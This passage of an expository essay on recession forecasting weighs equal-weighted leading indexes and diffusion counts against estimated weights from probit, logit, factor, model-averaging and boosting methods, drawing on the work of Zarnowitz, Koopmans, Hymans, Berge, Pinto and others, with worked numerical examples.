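Zarnowitz argues against replacing the index with the two or three indicators that have the best records, because recessions have different causes. An indicator that did best in the last few cycles may owe its success to the cause that happened to dominate them.

He also argues that averaging several indicators partly cancels the measurement errors in their latest figures and the effects of strikes, storms and other disturbances, if these are independent across indicators. If ten standardised indicators each carry independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in their average has a standard deviation of 1/√10, or 0.32. The scoring system gave the leading index 100 for smoothness, compared with an average of 68 for its components.

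Zarnowitz's main example of the danger is an experimental index that Stock and Watson published in 1989. They searched a large set of series over 1960–1988 and kept seven, three of them based on interest rates. Zarnowitz thought the index relied too heavily on interest rates, and it failed to predict the July 1990 peak. The example is weakened by the fact that the official index also did badly, since it began to fall only in July, the month of the peak.

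A later comparison supports combining indicators more clearly. *Comprehensive Benchmark Revisions of The Conference Board Leading Economic Index* (Levanon, Ozyildirim and colleagues, 2012) fitted a probit model of recessions to the index and to each component separately, with data from 1959 to 2011. The index had a QPS of 0.140, compared with 0.173 for unemployment claims, the best single component, and 0.201 for the interest-rate gap. These scores were calculated on the same data used to fit the models, but each model was small, so overfitting is unlikely to explain the difference.

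The comparison also shows that one useless series in ten adds only a little noise to the index. The real money supply had stopped being a useful leading indicator and had one of the worst scores, 0.272, but removing it improved the index's score only from 0.140 to 0.135. A forecaster who had relied mainly on the money supply would have lost nearly all ability to predict recessions.

Diversification protects an index when one indicator fails, but not when most of them do. Zarnowitz accepts that even one failure across the principal series would count heavily against the whole approach. The most serious case so far is the index's long fall after early 2022, which was not followed by a recession.

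### Why equal weights lose so little

A more general argument for equal weights does not depend on economics. The psychologist Robyn Dawes made it famous in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). An improper linear model is one whose weights are not chosen to best fit the data, such as a model with equal weights. In prediction problems such as forecasting students' grades, Dawes found that equal weights, also called unit weights, beat expert judgement and often matched or beat fitted weights on new cases. *Unit Weighting Schemes for Decision Making* (1975), by Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth, had already examined mathematically the conditions under which unit weights predict well.

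The reason is that two averages of the same positively correlated indicators are nearly the same series. Suppose that N standardised indicators each have a correlation r with every other, and that the ideal weights w_i add up to one. The correlation between the equal-weighted index and the ideal one is then

√[(1 + (N − 1)r) / (N × ((1 − r)S + r))], where S is the sum of the squared ideal weights.

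If five of ten indicators deserve three times the weight of the other five, an equal-weighted index has a correlation of 0.89 with the ideal index when the indicators are uncorrelated, and 0.98 when each pair has a correlation of 0.3. In the second case, if the ideal index had a correlation of 0.60 with later economic growth and the rest of growth were unpredictable, the equal-weighted index would have a correlation of 0.59. Fitted weights would have to be very close to the ideal ones to do better, and when they are estimated from few cases they usually aren't. Zarnowitz reports a 1982 test by Alan Auerbach in which the official index, which had nearly equal weights, forecast better on new data than a version with regression weights.

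The argument depends on three conditions. First, the forecaster must know the sign of each indicator's weight. If the ideal weights on two indicators are +1 and −1, their equal-weighted average has a correlation of zero with the ideal index. Second, no indicator can matter far more than the rest. If the ideal index in the example put all its weight on one of the ten indicators, its correlation with the equal-weighted index would drop to 0.61 with r at 0.3, and to 0.32 with uncorrelated indicators. Third, the sample must be small relative to the number of weights, since with enough data the fitted weights approach the ideal ones.

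Leading indicators meet the first condition reasonably well, because there are simple reasons to expect building permits or factory hours to fall before a recession. The second is open to dispute, because some forecasters believe that the gap between long and short interest rates is more useful for prediction than everything else on the list. If they are right, equal weights waste most of its predictive value.

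### Koopmans's objection

The most famous criticism of the indicator method predates the composite index. Koopmans (1947), in *Measurement Without Theory*, reviewed *Measuring Business Cycles* by Burns and Wesley Mitchell, who had also drawn up the NBER's first list of leading indicators in 1938. Koopmans compared their work with Kepler's. Kepler found regularities in the motion of the planets that Newton later explained, but Koopmans thought economists could not wait for a Newton of their own.

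Koopmans made three arguments. The first is that nobody can choose what to measure without some theory of what matters, and Burns and Mitchell had justified their seven main series in a few lines. The second is that economic statistics are the joint result of many people's behaviour, so a regularity among them can disappear when laws, technology or habits change. Unless economists trace the regularity to the underlying behaviour, it is "an instrument of unknown reliability" and doesn't help them judge the effects of a new policy. The third is that, without an explicit model of how chance enters the data, measures such as the length and amplitude of cycles waste much of the information in the original series.

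The first argument has lost some force. Moore and Shiskin's scoring gave economic significance a fifth of the total weight, and later reviewers required indicators to score at least 70% on it. In 2012 the Conference Board rejected new orders minus inventories, a candidate that had performed very well, partly because the theoretical case for it was doubtful. These checks are still far from the equations of behaviour that Koopmans wanted.

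His second argument holds up better. The money supply entered the index in 1975 with good scores. The Commerce Department had to switch to a broader measure in 1979 because banking deregulation had changed how people used their deposits, and by 2010 the Conference Board was considering dropping that measure too. Forecasters could not have used the indicator method to predict when the relationship would fail. An equal-weighted index limits the damage from any one failure, which is a reason to use many indicators but doesn't answer the charge that forecasters don't understand them. Estimated weights are at least as vulnerable to such failures, because they assume that both the direction and the relative strength of the relationships will last.

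### Does the index work in real time?

Diebold and Rudebusch raised a more practical objection in *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index* (1991). They found that the revised index improved forecasts of industrial production, but the versions the Commerce Department had published each month did not. They suspected that changes in the list of components explained the gap, since officials could choose new components that fitted past recessions.

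Zarnowitz replied that such tests are biased because they combine the first, error-ridden version of the leading index with final past values of the target series, which nobody had at the time. The point is fair in principle, but he conceded that revisions affect industrial production less than real GNP, so the bias in this test was probably modest.

McGuckin and Ozyildirim (2003) answered with new tests in *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index*, on behalf of the organisation that publishes the index. They compiled 407 monthly versions of the leading index, from December 1968 to October 2002. Their benchmark model predicted growth in the coincident index from its own past growth. They added the leading index to 36 versions of this model, with different horizons and numbers of past months. The table gives the average change in mean squared forecast error.

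| Period and components | Revised index | Index as known at the time | Models it failed to improve in real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–2002, as published | −34% | −8% | 3 of 36 |
| 1968–1988, as published | −37% | −8% | 7 of 36 |
| 1989–2002, as published | −20% | −10% | 2 of 36 |
| 1989–2002, 1989 list throughout | −14% | +2% | 18 of 36 |
| 1989–2002, 1996 list throughout | −15% | −12% | 6 of 36 |

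The real-time index therefore helped, but only a little. It cut the squared error by 8%, which is only about 4% off the typical error, and three-quarters of the gain on revised data disappeared in real time. McGuckin and Ozyildirim also report in a footnote that they could reproduce the negative result by applying Diebold and Rudebusch's approach to the longer sample. They attribute the disagreement to the models. Diebold and Rudebusch used monthly levels and one-month differences of industrial production, while McGuckin and Ozyildirim used growth over up to nine months in a broader target. The longer spans suit an index that leads by several months, but it is a concern that the conclusion depends on this choice.

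The forecast horizons are also shorter than their labels suggest. The version of the index available in December 1968 ended in October, so the first "one-month-ahead" forecast was for November, which was already over. The Conference Board shortened this delay in 2001 by estimating the components that arrive late, three of the ten at the time, so that the index released in March covers February instead of January.

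McGuckin, Ozyildirim and Zarnowitz (2003), in *A More Timely and Useful Index of Leading Indicators*, tested the change on real-time data for 1989–2002, using the 1996 components throughout. With the more timely index, squared errors were 6% to 9% lower than the benchmark's at horizons of one, three and six months. When the older index had to predict the same calendar months, its errors were about 40%, 20% and 2% larger than the benchmark's at those horizons. Part of that gap arises because the benchmark had one more month of data on the economy.

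All these tests cover growth in every month, and most months are in expansions, so a smaller average error does not necessarily mean better warning of recessions. McGuckin and Ozyildirim themselves thought the index needed improvement near turning points and recommended using it with a diffusion index.

Selection bias in the components also remains a concern. McGuckin and Ozyildirim found no sign that officials had picked components by fitting them to past data, and most changes they reviewed had routine causes, such as a discontinued series. But they could not rule out selection bias, and the 1996 list happened to remove two false signals from the index's history. The 1996 list's advantage over the 1989 list in the table also comes partly from hindsight, since its designers had seen the first half of the test period.

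For the 2012 revision, the Conference Board ranked candidates by how well they had signalled past recessions. In a simulated real-time test over 1996–2011, Levanon and colleagues found squared errors 10% to 47% lower with the new components than with the old. The new components also lengthened the index's lead before the December 2007 peak from 5 months to 21. But the Board chose them after the recession that followed, which makes up a large part of the test.

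## The case for weights estimated from past recessions

Equal weights lose little accuracy when the indicators should have roughly equal weight. Forecasters who estimate weights think leading indicators differ too much for that. Some separate recessions from expansions far better than others, some turn much earlier, and some largely repeat one another. A count or an equal-weighted index ignores these differences, although past recessions provide some information about each.

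### How much the indicators differ

Berge (2013), in *Predicting Recessions with Leading Indicators*, fitted a separate logit model to each of 18 monthly indicators, using US data from 1973 to 2013. The table shows the AUC of seven of these models for recession in the current month and at later dates.

| Indicator | Current month | 6 months ahead | 12 months ahead | 24 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
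| New claims for unemployment insurance | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Industrial production | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Housing permits | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Share prices | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Money supply (M2) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Ten-year minus three-month Treasury yield | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| BAA corporate bond yield minus ten-year Treasury yield | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

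The gap between long and short Treasury yields forecast recessions twelve months ahead with an AUC of 0.89, while share prices had an AUC of 0.58, which is little better than chance. The Conference Board gives share prices and a similar yield gap the same weight. Berge calculated these figures on the data he used to fit the models, which contain only six recessions, but a model with a single indicator has little room to overfit.

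Indicators also differ in when their readings are most informative. Davig and Smalter Hall (2016), in *Recession Forecasting Using Bayesian Classification*, found that for payroll growth and the purchasing managers' production index, the latest month was the most informative and readings from ten months earlier had almost no value. The yield gap was most informative after four months and share prices after six. An index that averages the latest readings of all four therefore mixes evidence about different dates.

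Alan Greenspan, who later chaired the Federal Reserve, complained about overlap among the leading indicators in a published comment on Hymans's *On the Use of Leading Indicators to Predict Cyclical Turning Points* (1973). The official list at the time included new orders for durable goods and contracts for plant and equipment, and both relied heavily on the same orders for capital goods.

### The best weight for a yes-or-no signal

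In the simplest case, an indicator either signals a recession or does not. Suppose it has a hit rate of p and a false-alarm rate of q. By Bayes' rule, a signal multiplies the odds of recession by p/q, and no signal multiplies them by (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is below one for any useful indicator.

A forecaster can multiply these factors across indicators if the signals are conditionally independent. This means that among recession months, and separately among expansion months, one indicator's signal gives no information about another's. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is the log evidence for recession. The weight of an indicator is the difference that its signal makes to this sum:

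w = ln(p/q) − ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] = ln[p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))]

Engineers use the same formula, the Chair–Varshney rule, to combine reports from many sensors. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (2026) states that the rule is optimal when the signals are conditionally independent and their probabilities are known. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) explains that the user also needs a threshold, which depends on how common the event is and how serious each kind of error is.

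Consider one strong indicator with p = 0.8 and q = 0.1, and four weak ones with p = 0.6 and q = 0.4.

| | Log evidence if it signals | Log evidence if it does not | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong indicator | +2.08 | −1.50 | 3.58 |
| Each weak indicator | +0.41 | −0.41 | 0.81 |

If only the strong indicator signals, the log evidence for recession is 2.08 − 1.62 = 0.46. If only the four weak ones signal, it is 1.62 − 1.50 = 0.12, although more indicators signal. If 12% of months are recession months, the probability of recession is 18% in the first case and 13% in the second, so neither justifies forecasting one. The probability passes 50% only when the strong indicator and at least two weak ones signal together.

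That rule and three simpler ones perform as follows in this example:

| Rule for forecasting a recession | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of the five signal | 75% | 21% |
| At least four of the five signal | 41% | 4% |
| The strong indicator signals | 80% | 10% |
| The strong indicator and at least two weak ones signal | 66% | 5% |

Counting to three is worse on both measures than ignoring the four weak indicators. The weighted rule has nearly the same false-alarm rate as counting to four, but it catches about 60% more recession months. Leaving the weak indicators off the list because of their past record would also be a form of weighting, since it gives them an estimated weight of zero.

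Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, show how many weak signals it takes to replace a strong one. They study experts who vote yes or no on a question whose two answers are equally likely. Each expert has their own fixed probability r of being right. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush had proved in 1982 that the best weight for an expert's vote in this setting is ln[r/(1 − r)]. Berend and Kontorovich prove that the group's probability of error falls roughly exponentially with the sum of (r − ½) × ln[r/(1 − r)] over its members. An expert who is right 90% of the time adds 0.88 to this sum and one who is right 60% of the time adds 0.04, so it takes about 22 of the weaker experts to match the stronger one.

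### When counting is the best rule

If the signals are conditionally independent and have equal weights, each one raises the log evidence by the same amount, so the forecaster needs only the number of signals. *Distributed Detection of a Non-cooperative Target via Generalized Locally-optimum Approaches* (2016) notes that the count is equivalent to the weighted sum for sensors that all have the same hit rate and the same false-alarm rate. The equivalence also holds when these rates differ, as long as the weights are equal. An indicator with p = 0.9 and q = 0.4 has a weight of 2.60, and so does one with p = 0.6 and q = 0.1.

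*Regret-weighted Bayes Fusion for Distributed Experimental Design* (2026) lists reasons why a majority vote is usually not the best rule, including unequal prior probabilities, unequal losses and unequal reliability. Only unequal reliability is a serious problem for counting indicators. Recessions are rare, and missing one may do more harm than a false alarm, but a forecaster can allow for both by changing the number of signals she requires. Changing that number cannot correct for unequal reliability, because one strong signal still counts for less than four weak ones.

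Conditional independence is a strict requirement too. If the four weak indicators are really the same series published under four names, their joint signal is worth 0.41, not 1.62. When they signal and the strong indicator does not, the log evidence is then −1.10 instead of +0.12, although the count is still four against one. A count can be the best rule for overlapping signals if they are interchangeable, with the same reliability and the same overlap between every pair. Leading indicators are not interchangeable, because two series on orders have much more in common with each other than either has with the yield gap.

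### Overlap and negative weights

Most indicators are continuous, and most are correlated. The linear discriminant extends the log-evidence calculation to this case. It is the best rule if the readings are normally distributed within each phase of the cycle, with the same variances and correlations in both phases. Take two indicators, A and B, on a scale where each has a standard deviation of 1 within a phase. Let d_A and d_B be the amounts by which their averages are lower in recession months than in expansion months, and let ρ be the correlation between them within a phase. The weights are

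w_A = (d_A − ρ·d_B)/(1 − ρ²) and w_B = (d_B − ρ·d_A)/(1 − ρ²)

If ρ is zero, each weight is the indicator's own gap. If d_B is smaller than ρ·d_A, the weight on B is negative, even though B falls in recessions.

For example, if d_A = 1.5, d_B = 0.9 and ρ = 0.8, the weights are in the ratio 0.78 to −0.30. The AUC is 0.81 for the equal-weighted average of A and B, 0.86 for A alone and 0.87 for the discriminant. B helps mainly because it reflects disturbances it shares with A. When a storm depresses both series, subtracting part of B's fall removes some of the storm's effect from A. A fall in B is still a sign of recession by itself, and the negative weight applies only when the forecaster also knows A.

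Hymans asked why the official leading index did not use a regression to set its weights. He regressed the Commerce Department's coincident index, adjusted for inflation, on the 12 leading indicators of the time, with monthly data from 1948 to early 1972. He lagged each indicator by its median lead and included a trend. Nine of the 12 indicators contributed significantly, but five of those had negative weights, including the factory workweek and building permits, two of the most traditional leading indicators. John Maher had found similar negative signs in 1957 when he forecast industrial production.

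Some of these signs may reflect overlap. Hymans's explanation was that a regression chooses the weights that best fit the whole period and treats an error of a given size the same in every month. A close fit in the many months between turning points can therefore outweigh a bad fit at the turns, which a leading index is meant to identify. He thought it defensible, for the reason Zarnowitz later gave, to average many indicators with positive weights that reflect their reliability at turning points.

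Even on the data used to fit it, the regression had a standard error of 2.59 points, only slightly lower than the 2.85 for a regression on the official index and a trend. In Hymans's tests at turning points, the official index generally did better than the regression. This is evidence against choosing weights to fit growth in every month, but not against choosing them to separate recessions from expansions.

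### Fitting the weights to recession dates

A probit or logit model uses the recession dates themselves as the target. For a forecast h months ahead, the logit is

ln[P/(1 − P)] = a + b_1·x_1t + b_2·x_2t + … + b_N·x_Nt

where P is the probability of recession in month t + h. A probit puts the same weighted sum through the cumulative normal curve instead, with very similar results. The computer searches for the values of a and the b's that make the actual sequence of recessions and expansions as probable as possible. A recession month to which the model gives a probability of 70% adds ln 0.70 = −0.36 to the score, while one with a probability of 2% adds −3.91. Confident mistakes therefore influence the weights much more than hesitant ones.

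If the indicators are conditionally independent yes-or-no signals, the logit's weights approach ln[p(1 − q)/(q(1 − p))] as the sample grows. The logit doesn't require independence, because it estimates each weight with the other indicators held constant. It can therefore give overlapping series smaller or negative weights.

An indicator's effect on the probability also depends on the other indicators' readings. In a probit, a rise of 0.5 in the weighted sum can lift the probability from 12% to 25%, or from 50% to 69%. A bad reading from one indicator therefore raises the probability more when the others already look weak.

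Davig and Smalter Hall use a simpler alternative called naive Bayes. It estimates how each indicator behaves in recessions and in expansions, then adds the log evidence as though the indicators were independent. If they are independent and normally distributed, with equal variances in both phases, naive Bayes and the logit give the same answer in large samples. Naive Bayes cannot give an indicator a negative weight merely because it overlaps with another, which meets one of Hymans's concerns, but it double counts the evidence that overlapping indicators share. Davig and Smalter Hall's main model has 44 inputs, the current value and ten lags of four indicators, and successive months of payroll growth are certainly not independent. They cite theoretical and practical results showing that naive Bayes can classify well despite this.

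Davig and Smalter Hall also find that the variances differ between recessions and expansions, so the evidence from an indicator is no longer proportional to its reading and no fixed weight can reproduce it. Suppose an indicator has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in expansions, but a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 2 in recessions. A reading of −3 adds 3.3 to the log evidence for recession, while a reading of −1 subtracts 0.2. Even a reading of +3 adds 1.8, because such extreme values are rarer in expansions than in recessions.

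### Weights from common movement

Factor models estimate weights without using recession dates. In the dynamic factor model that Marcellino describes, the change in each series is the sum of its response to a common factor and its own separate movement. The forecaster estimates the responses and infers the factor from all the series together. In the simplest version, the weight of a series is proportional to its response divided by the variance of its own movement. For standardised series, a response of 0.8 implies an own variance of 0.36, and a response of 0.4 implies 0.84. The first series therefore gets 4.7 times the weight of the second, although its response is only twice as large.

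A factor index, which weights series by how strongly they move together, is sensible when all the series measure the same thing with different amounts of noise. Stock and Watson first used the method on four indicators of current activity, which fit that description fairly well. Marcellino notes that their index turned out very similar to the Conference Board's equal-weighted one. Leading indicators are more varied, and a factor index gives most weight to the largest group of similar series. Berge sees no clear reason why the factor that best explains the variation in a set of indicators should also be the one that best predicts recessions.

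Suppose four similar series, such as measures of orders, have correlations of 0.7 with each other. A fifth series, a yield gap, has a correlation of 0.1 with each of them. All five are equally informative, with averages one standard deviation lower in recession months. The table gives the share of the total weight under each method, with the first principal component as the factor index.

| Method | Each of the four similar series | Yield gap | AUC |
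|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 20% | 20% | 0.83 |
| Factor index | 24% | 5% | 0.80 |
| Linear discriminant | 14% | 43% | 0.84 |

A series that overlaps with the others gets more weight in the factor index and less in the discriminant. Equal weights do almost as well as the discriminant in this example because all five indicators are equally informative. If the yield gap's average is instead two standard deviations lower in recessions, the AUC is 0.94 for the discriminant, 0.92 for the yield gap alone, 0.87 for equal weights and 0.81 for the factor index.

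Heij and colleagues proposed a compromise that minimises a weighted average of two errors, the error in reproducing the indicators from the index and the error in predicting the target. The result ranges from the first principal component, when nearly all the emphasis is on reproducing the indicators, to something close to an ordinary regression, when nearly all of it is on predicting the target. They choose among six settings between these extremes by cross-validation, which tests each setting on data left out of the fitting.

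### Averaging over possible models

A forecaster with 18 indicators must also decide which ones to include. Taking a simple average of 18 single-indicator forecasts avoids the decision, but the uninformative forecasts dilute the good ones. If one model gives a recession probability of 90% and nine uninformative models each give 12%, their average is about 20%. Berge found that his equally weighted forecasts had this weakness and stayed close to the average frequency of recessions.

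Bayesian model averaging considers every possible list of indicators. With 18 candidates there are 2^18 lists, or 262,144. The forecaster fits a model to each list and averages the forecasts, weighting each model by its probability given the data. Berge treats all models as equally likely at the start and uses a standard approximation based on how well each one fits. In its usual form, the weight is proportional to

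L × n^(−k/2)

where L is the probability that the fitted model assigns to the observed recessions and expansions, k is the number of indicators and n is the number of months. With 470 months, each extra indicator divides the weight by √470, or about 22. An indicator must therefore make the observed history about 22 times as probable to justify its place.

Suppose one model uses only the yield gap, and adding building permits makes the history 7.4 times as probable. The larger model gets 7.4/22, or about a third, of the smaller model's weight. If these are the only two models, the one with permits gets 25% of the total weight. An indicator's inclusion probability is the sum of the weights of all models that contain it. This probability plays a similar role to the weight in a composite index, but the fitted models determine the direction and strength of the indicator's effect.

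Each additional candidate predictor doubles the number of possible lists. Owyang, Piger and Wall (2013), in *Forecasting National Recessions Using State Level Data*, used this kind of averaging in a probit model because they added employment growth in individual states to the usual national indicators. An ordinary probit would need a separate weight for each predictor, and the data contain few recessions from which to estimate those weights.

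### Building the weights in small steps

Boosting is a machine-learning method that adds indicators gradually instead of comparing every list. Berge's version works as follows:

1. Start with the same recession probability for every month.
2. Calculate the gap between the outcome, 1 or 0, and the current probability in each month.
3. Fit each of the 18 indicators to these gaps separately and select the one that fits best.
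4. Add one tenth of its fitted effect to the model, recalculate the probabilities and return to step 2.
5. Choose the number of rounds that gives the best score after a penalty for complexity.

An indicator's final weight is the sum of its small steps. An indicator that overlaps with one already in the model explains little of the remaining gaps, so it is less likely to be selected. An indicator that is never selected has a weight of zero.

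Most of the weights in Berge's models are smaller than in a logit with all 18 indicators. In the model for recession 12 months ahead, only five indicators have nonzero weights. The weight on the yield gap is 1.8 times as large as in the full logit, while the weights on the other four are less than half as large. Stopping the estimation early is the main protection against overfitting, because the result would approach the full logit if the steps continued indefinitely.

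Berge also fits a version in which each step adds a smooth curve instead of a straight line. An indicator's effect can then vary with its level, so a yield gap twice as negative need not have twice the effect. This makes the model much more flexible, but it also means the model can fit more chance patterns in the few recessions available.

### Why the weights should change with the horizon

A forecast for this month and a forecast for next year need different weights. New claims for unemployment insurance rise after employers have begun to lay people off, so they are good evidence that a recession is under way. The yield gap partly reflects what investors expect the Federal Reserve to do with short-term interest rates, and changes in interest rates take time to affect spending.

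Berge's AUC figures give a rough idea of how much the weights should change with the forecast horizon. If claims and the yield gap are independent and normally distributed, with equal variances in both phases, the AUCs imply that claims should have almost four times the weight of the yield gap for the current month. For 12 months ahead, the yield gap should have about three times the weight of claims. Equal weights would be right only at a horizon of a few months.

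The estimated models shift in the same direction. In Berge's model averaging, employment, housing and a measure of stress in bank lending have high inclusion probabilities for the current month. At 12 months, only the yield gap has an inclusion probability above 10%. Heij and colleagues forecast growth in the coincident index instead of recession dates. Their target-based index correlated most strongly with building permits at horizons of three and six months, and with the interest-rate gap at 12 and 24 months. Berge's models for 18 and 24 months are harder to interpret because they give considerable weight to the dollar's exchange rate, which had almost no predictive value alone.

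Hymans had tried to build lead times into a single index 40 years earlier. He divided each indicator's movements into cycles of 60, 40, 30 and 24 months. For each cycle length, he measured how far the indicator ran ahead of the coincident index and how closely the two moved together, then shifted the indicator by its lead and weighted it by the strength of the relationship. In his illustration, an indicator that leads by five months with a squared correlation of 0.8 gets a weight of √0.8, or 0.89, and one that leads by seven months with a squared correlation of 0.5 gets 0.71. An indicator that lags at a given cycle length gets no weight at that length.

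From 1949 to 1971, this index gave seven months of false peak signals, compared with 28 for the official index. But its signals came only zero to two months before the five peaks. A version restricted to leads of five months or more turned about two months earlier on average, but had 20 months of false signals. John Early of the Bureau of Labor Statistics pointed out that Hymans had tested the index on the same data that set its weights. More than half of the total weight also depended on the 60-month and 40-month cycles, and the data covered only five of the first and seven or eight of the second.

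## What is lost when each indicator is reduced to rising or falling

A count of indicators differs from their equal-weighted average only in discarding the size of each change. The count can still indicate how large the average change was, because a deeper average fall usually pushes more series below zero. How well this works depends on how much the series differ from one another in a given month.

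### When breadth reveals depth

Suppose that one month's standardised changes follow a normal distribution across indicators, with mean m and standard deviation s. The equal-weighted index estimates m. The spread s measures how much the indicators differ from each other in that month, while standardisation deals with how much each one varies over time. The count then follows from m and s:

share rising = Φ(m/s)

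Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The share of indicators that rise is 69% when m/s is +0.5 and 31% when it is −0.5. A forecaster who knows s can estimate the average change from this share. With s = 1, a share of 40% implies an average change of about −0.25. Between 30% and 70%, the share is almost a linear function of m/s, and each drop of 0.1 in m/s lowers it by nearly four percentage points.

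If s stays the same and there are many series, the count and the average rank months in the same order. They would have the same AUC, and any threshold on one would correspond to a threshold on the other.

This works only because the series differ. If s were zero, they would all rise or fall together, and the share rising could only be 0% or 100%. Sarte (2010) makes the same point about business surveys in *Learning About Informational Rigidities from Sectoral Data and Diffusion Indices*, where he argues that a diffusion index of firms' answers would be useless if all firms were identical and fully informed.

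Sarte's work also offers an answer to Moore's puzzle about why the purchasing agents' count was smoother than a count of industries. He models survey respondents in 124 manufacturing industries from 1972 to 2009 and estimates that they update their information about their own firm's output only every 16 months on average. Their answers therefore leave out much of the monthly noise. Cycles of two to eight years account for about 60% of the variance of the purchasing managers' production index, compared with 23% of the variance of growth in manufacturing output. If Sarte is right, the smoothness comes from the respondents, and a forecaster who counts official series should not expect the same smoothness.

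### When the same count means different things

The link between breadth and depth breaks if the spread changes or if nearly all the series move the same way.

| Average change (m) | Spread (s) | Share rising |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 31% |
| −1.0 | 2 | 31% |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 16% |
| −2.0 | 1 | 2.3% |
| −3.0 | 1 | 0.1% |

The average fall in the second row is twice as deep as in the first, but the count is the same. The fall in the third row is half as deep as in the second, but looks much worse judging by the count. A forecaster needs the sizes of the changes, not just their signs, to calculate s every month and see what happened.

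The last two rows show the index approaching its lower limit. With 266 industries, about six would still be growing at m/s = −2 and probably none at −3, so the count would barely change even though the fall was 50% deeper. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) guide *Diffusion indexes of state and metropolitan area employment changes* explains that a reading of 0 means every component fell. At that point the index cannot fall further, even if the declines deepen.

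A diffusion index of many series seldom falls to zero. The lowest reading for 2008 and 2009 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Diffusion indexes of employment change* (2012) is 15.8%, for 266 industries in March 2009. That corresponds to a mean change about one standard deviation below zero. An index of only a few series reaches zero more easily. With a mean change one standard deviation below zero, ten independent indicators have an 18% chance of all falling.

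### How much precision the signs give up

Even when the spread is stable, the count is usually a noisier measure of the average change, m, than the average of the readings is. The average of N independent readings with standard deviation s has a variance of s²/N. In large samples, their median has a variance of 1/(4g²N), where g is the height of the distribution at the median. Stock and Watson (2014), in *Estimating turning points using large data sets*, use these formulas for the dates of turning points, but they apply here too. When m is near zero, the count is as precise as the median, because both depend only on how many readings lie on each side of a point.

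For normal data, g is 0.40/s, so the estimate of m from the count has 1.57 times the variance of the average. The count's relative efficiency is 1/1.57, or about 64%, which means a forecaster can estimate m about as precisely from the signs of 100 indicators as from the full changes of 64. She could make up the loss by counting 16 indicators instead of averaging ten, if the extra six are as good as the rest.

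The efficiency drops as the fall deepens:

| m/s | Share rising | Efficiency of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 58% |
| −1 | 16% | 44% |
| −2 | 2% | 13% |

These figures assume the forecaster knows s, which she needs to convert the share of indicators rising into the size of the average change. The count is therefore fairly good for judging whether the average change is above or below zero, but poor for distinguishing a bad recession from a terrible one.

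The count is more precise than the average if extreme readings are common. The double-exponential distribution, for example, has a sharper peak and fatter tails than the normal. Its g is 0.71/s, so the count has half the variance of the average, or an efficiency of 200%. A less extreme case is probably more realistic. If nine readings in ten come from one normal distribution and the tenth comes from another that is three times as wide, the count and the average have almost exactly the same precision.

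Stock and Watson adjusted their data for outliers before estimating a factor index, so extreme values are a practical problem for forecasters who use the size of each change. But limiting each change to, say, three standard deviations removes most of the damage and loses little information when the data are normally distributed.

The efficiency figures also rest on the assumption that extreme readings are noise around a common movement. But a collapse in building permits while everything else holds up, as in month A of the earlier two-month example, may be the one reading that matters. If so, the count would lose that information by recording the collapse as just one falling indicator.

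Much of what the simple count loses comes from treating a tiny rise and a tiny fall as opposites, so a forecaster can do better with three categories: clearly rising, clearly falling and little changed. For normal data near m = 0, the best dividing lines are about 0.6 standard deviations either side of zero, and the share clearly rising minus the share clearly falling then has an efficiency of 81%. The exact lines don't matter much, since the efficiency is still 79% if a third of the readings count as little changed.

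### Breadth and size in employment growth

Pinto, Sarte and Sharp (2020), in *The Information Content and Statistical Properties of Diffusion Indexes*, used the roughly 264 industries in the BLS employment count to measure how much of the variation in US employment growth comes from breadth and how much from size. The breadth part is the share of industries growing minus the share shrinking, multiplied by the average growth of a growing industry, which was 3.8% at an annual rate. The size part measures whether growing industries grew faster, or shrinking ones shrank faster, than usual. An interaction term covers months when both breadth and size were unusual. The table gives the standard deviations for 1990–2014 from the 2015 working paper, *Learning About Consumer Uncertainty from Qualitative Surveys*, and the shares of variance calculated from them.

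| Part of employment growth | Standard deviation (points) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 2.8 | 100% |
| Breadth | 1.8 | 41% |
| Size | 0.9 | 10% |
| Interaction | 0.7 | 6% |
| Parts moving together | | 42% |

Pinto and his co-authors conclude that employment growth mostly reflects breadth. Breadth is the largest single part, but it accounts for most of the variance only if much of the last row is also counted as breadth.

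A count does not miss 59% of the information either. If the normal model held exactly and the spread s never changed, a count of many industries would reveal the average change m perfectly. When m fell, fewer industries would grow, and those still growing would grow more slowly. For movements around zero, the breadth part would then have a standard deviation 64% as large as the total, and the size part 36%. The actual figures are 64% and 32%, about what a stable spread would produce, so the count already implies most of the size part. The main departure from the model is the interaction term, which should be close to zero in ordinary months.

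That term matters mainly in recessions. Pinto and his co-authors find that in severe downturns, size contributes as much as breadth to the fall in employment, and the interaction adds to the fall. Some of this would happen even with a constant spread, because breadth can't increase much once most components are falling. In the normal model, breadth accounts for 54% of a fall from m/s = 0 to −1, but only 38% of a fall to −2 and 20% of a fall to −4.

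The pandemic was the extreme case. Pinto (2025), in *Understanding Diffusion Indexes*, updates the employment analysis and finds that breadth explained a substantial part of the changes until 2020. Size then dominated both the collapse and the recovery, since job losses hit many industries at once. A count is therefore least useful for measuring a recession's depth when the recession is deepest.

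The count tracks other series less well than it tracks employment. *Monitoring Economic Activity in Real Time Using Diffusion Indices* (Pinto, Waddell and Sarte, 2015) reports that in the Richmond Fed's district, wage growth relative to its average often had the opposite sign from what breadth suggested. Pinto's explanation is that the share of firms raising wages can stay about the same while the raises get larger. The fit also varies by location. *Predicting Economic Activity through Richmond Fed Surveys* (Waddell, 2015) reports that breadth explains most of the variation in employment growth in Virginia and the Carolinas, but less in Maryland, West Virginia and the District of Columbia.

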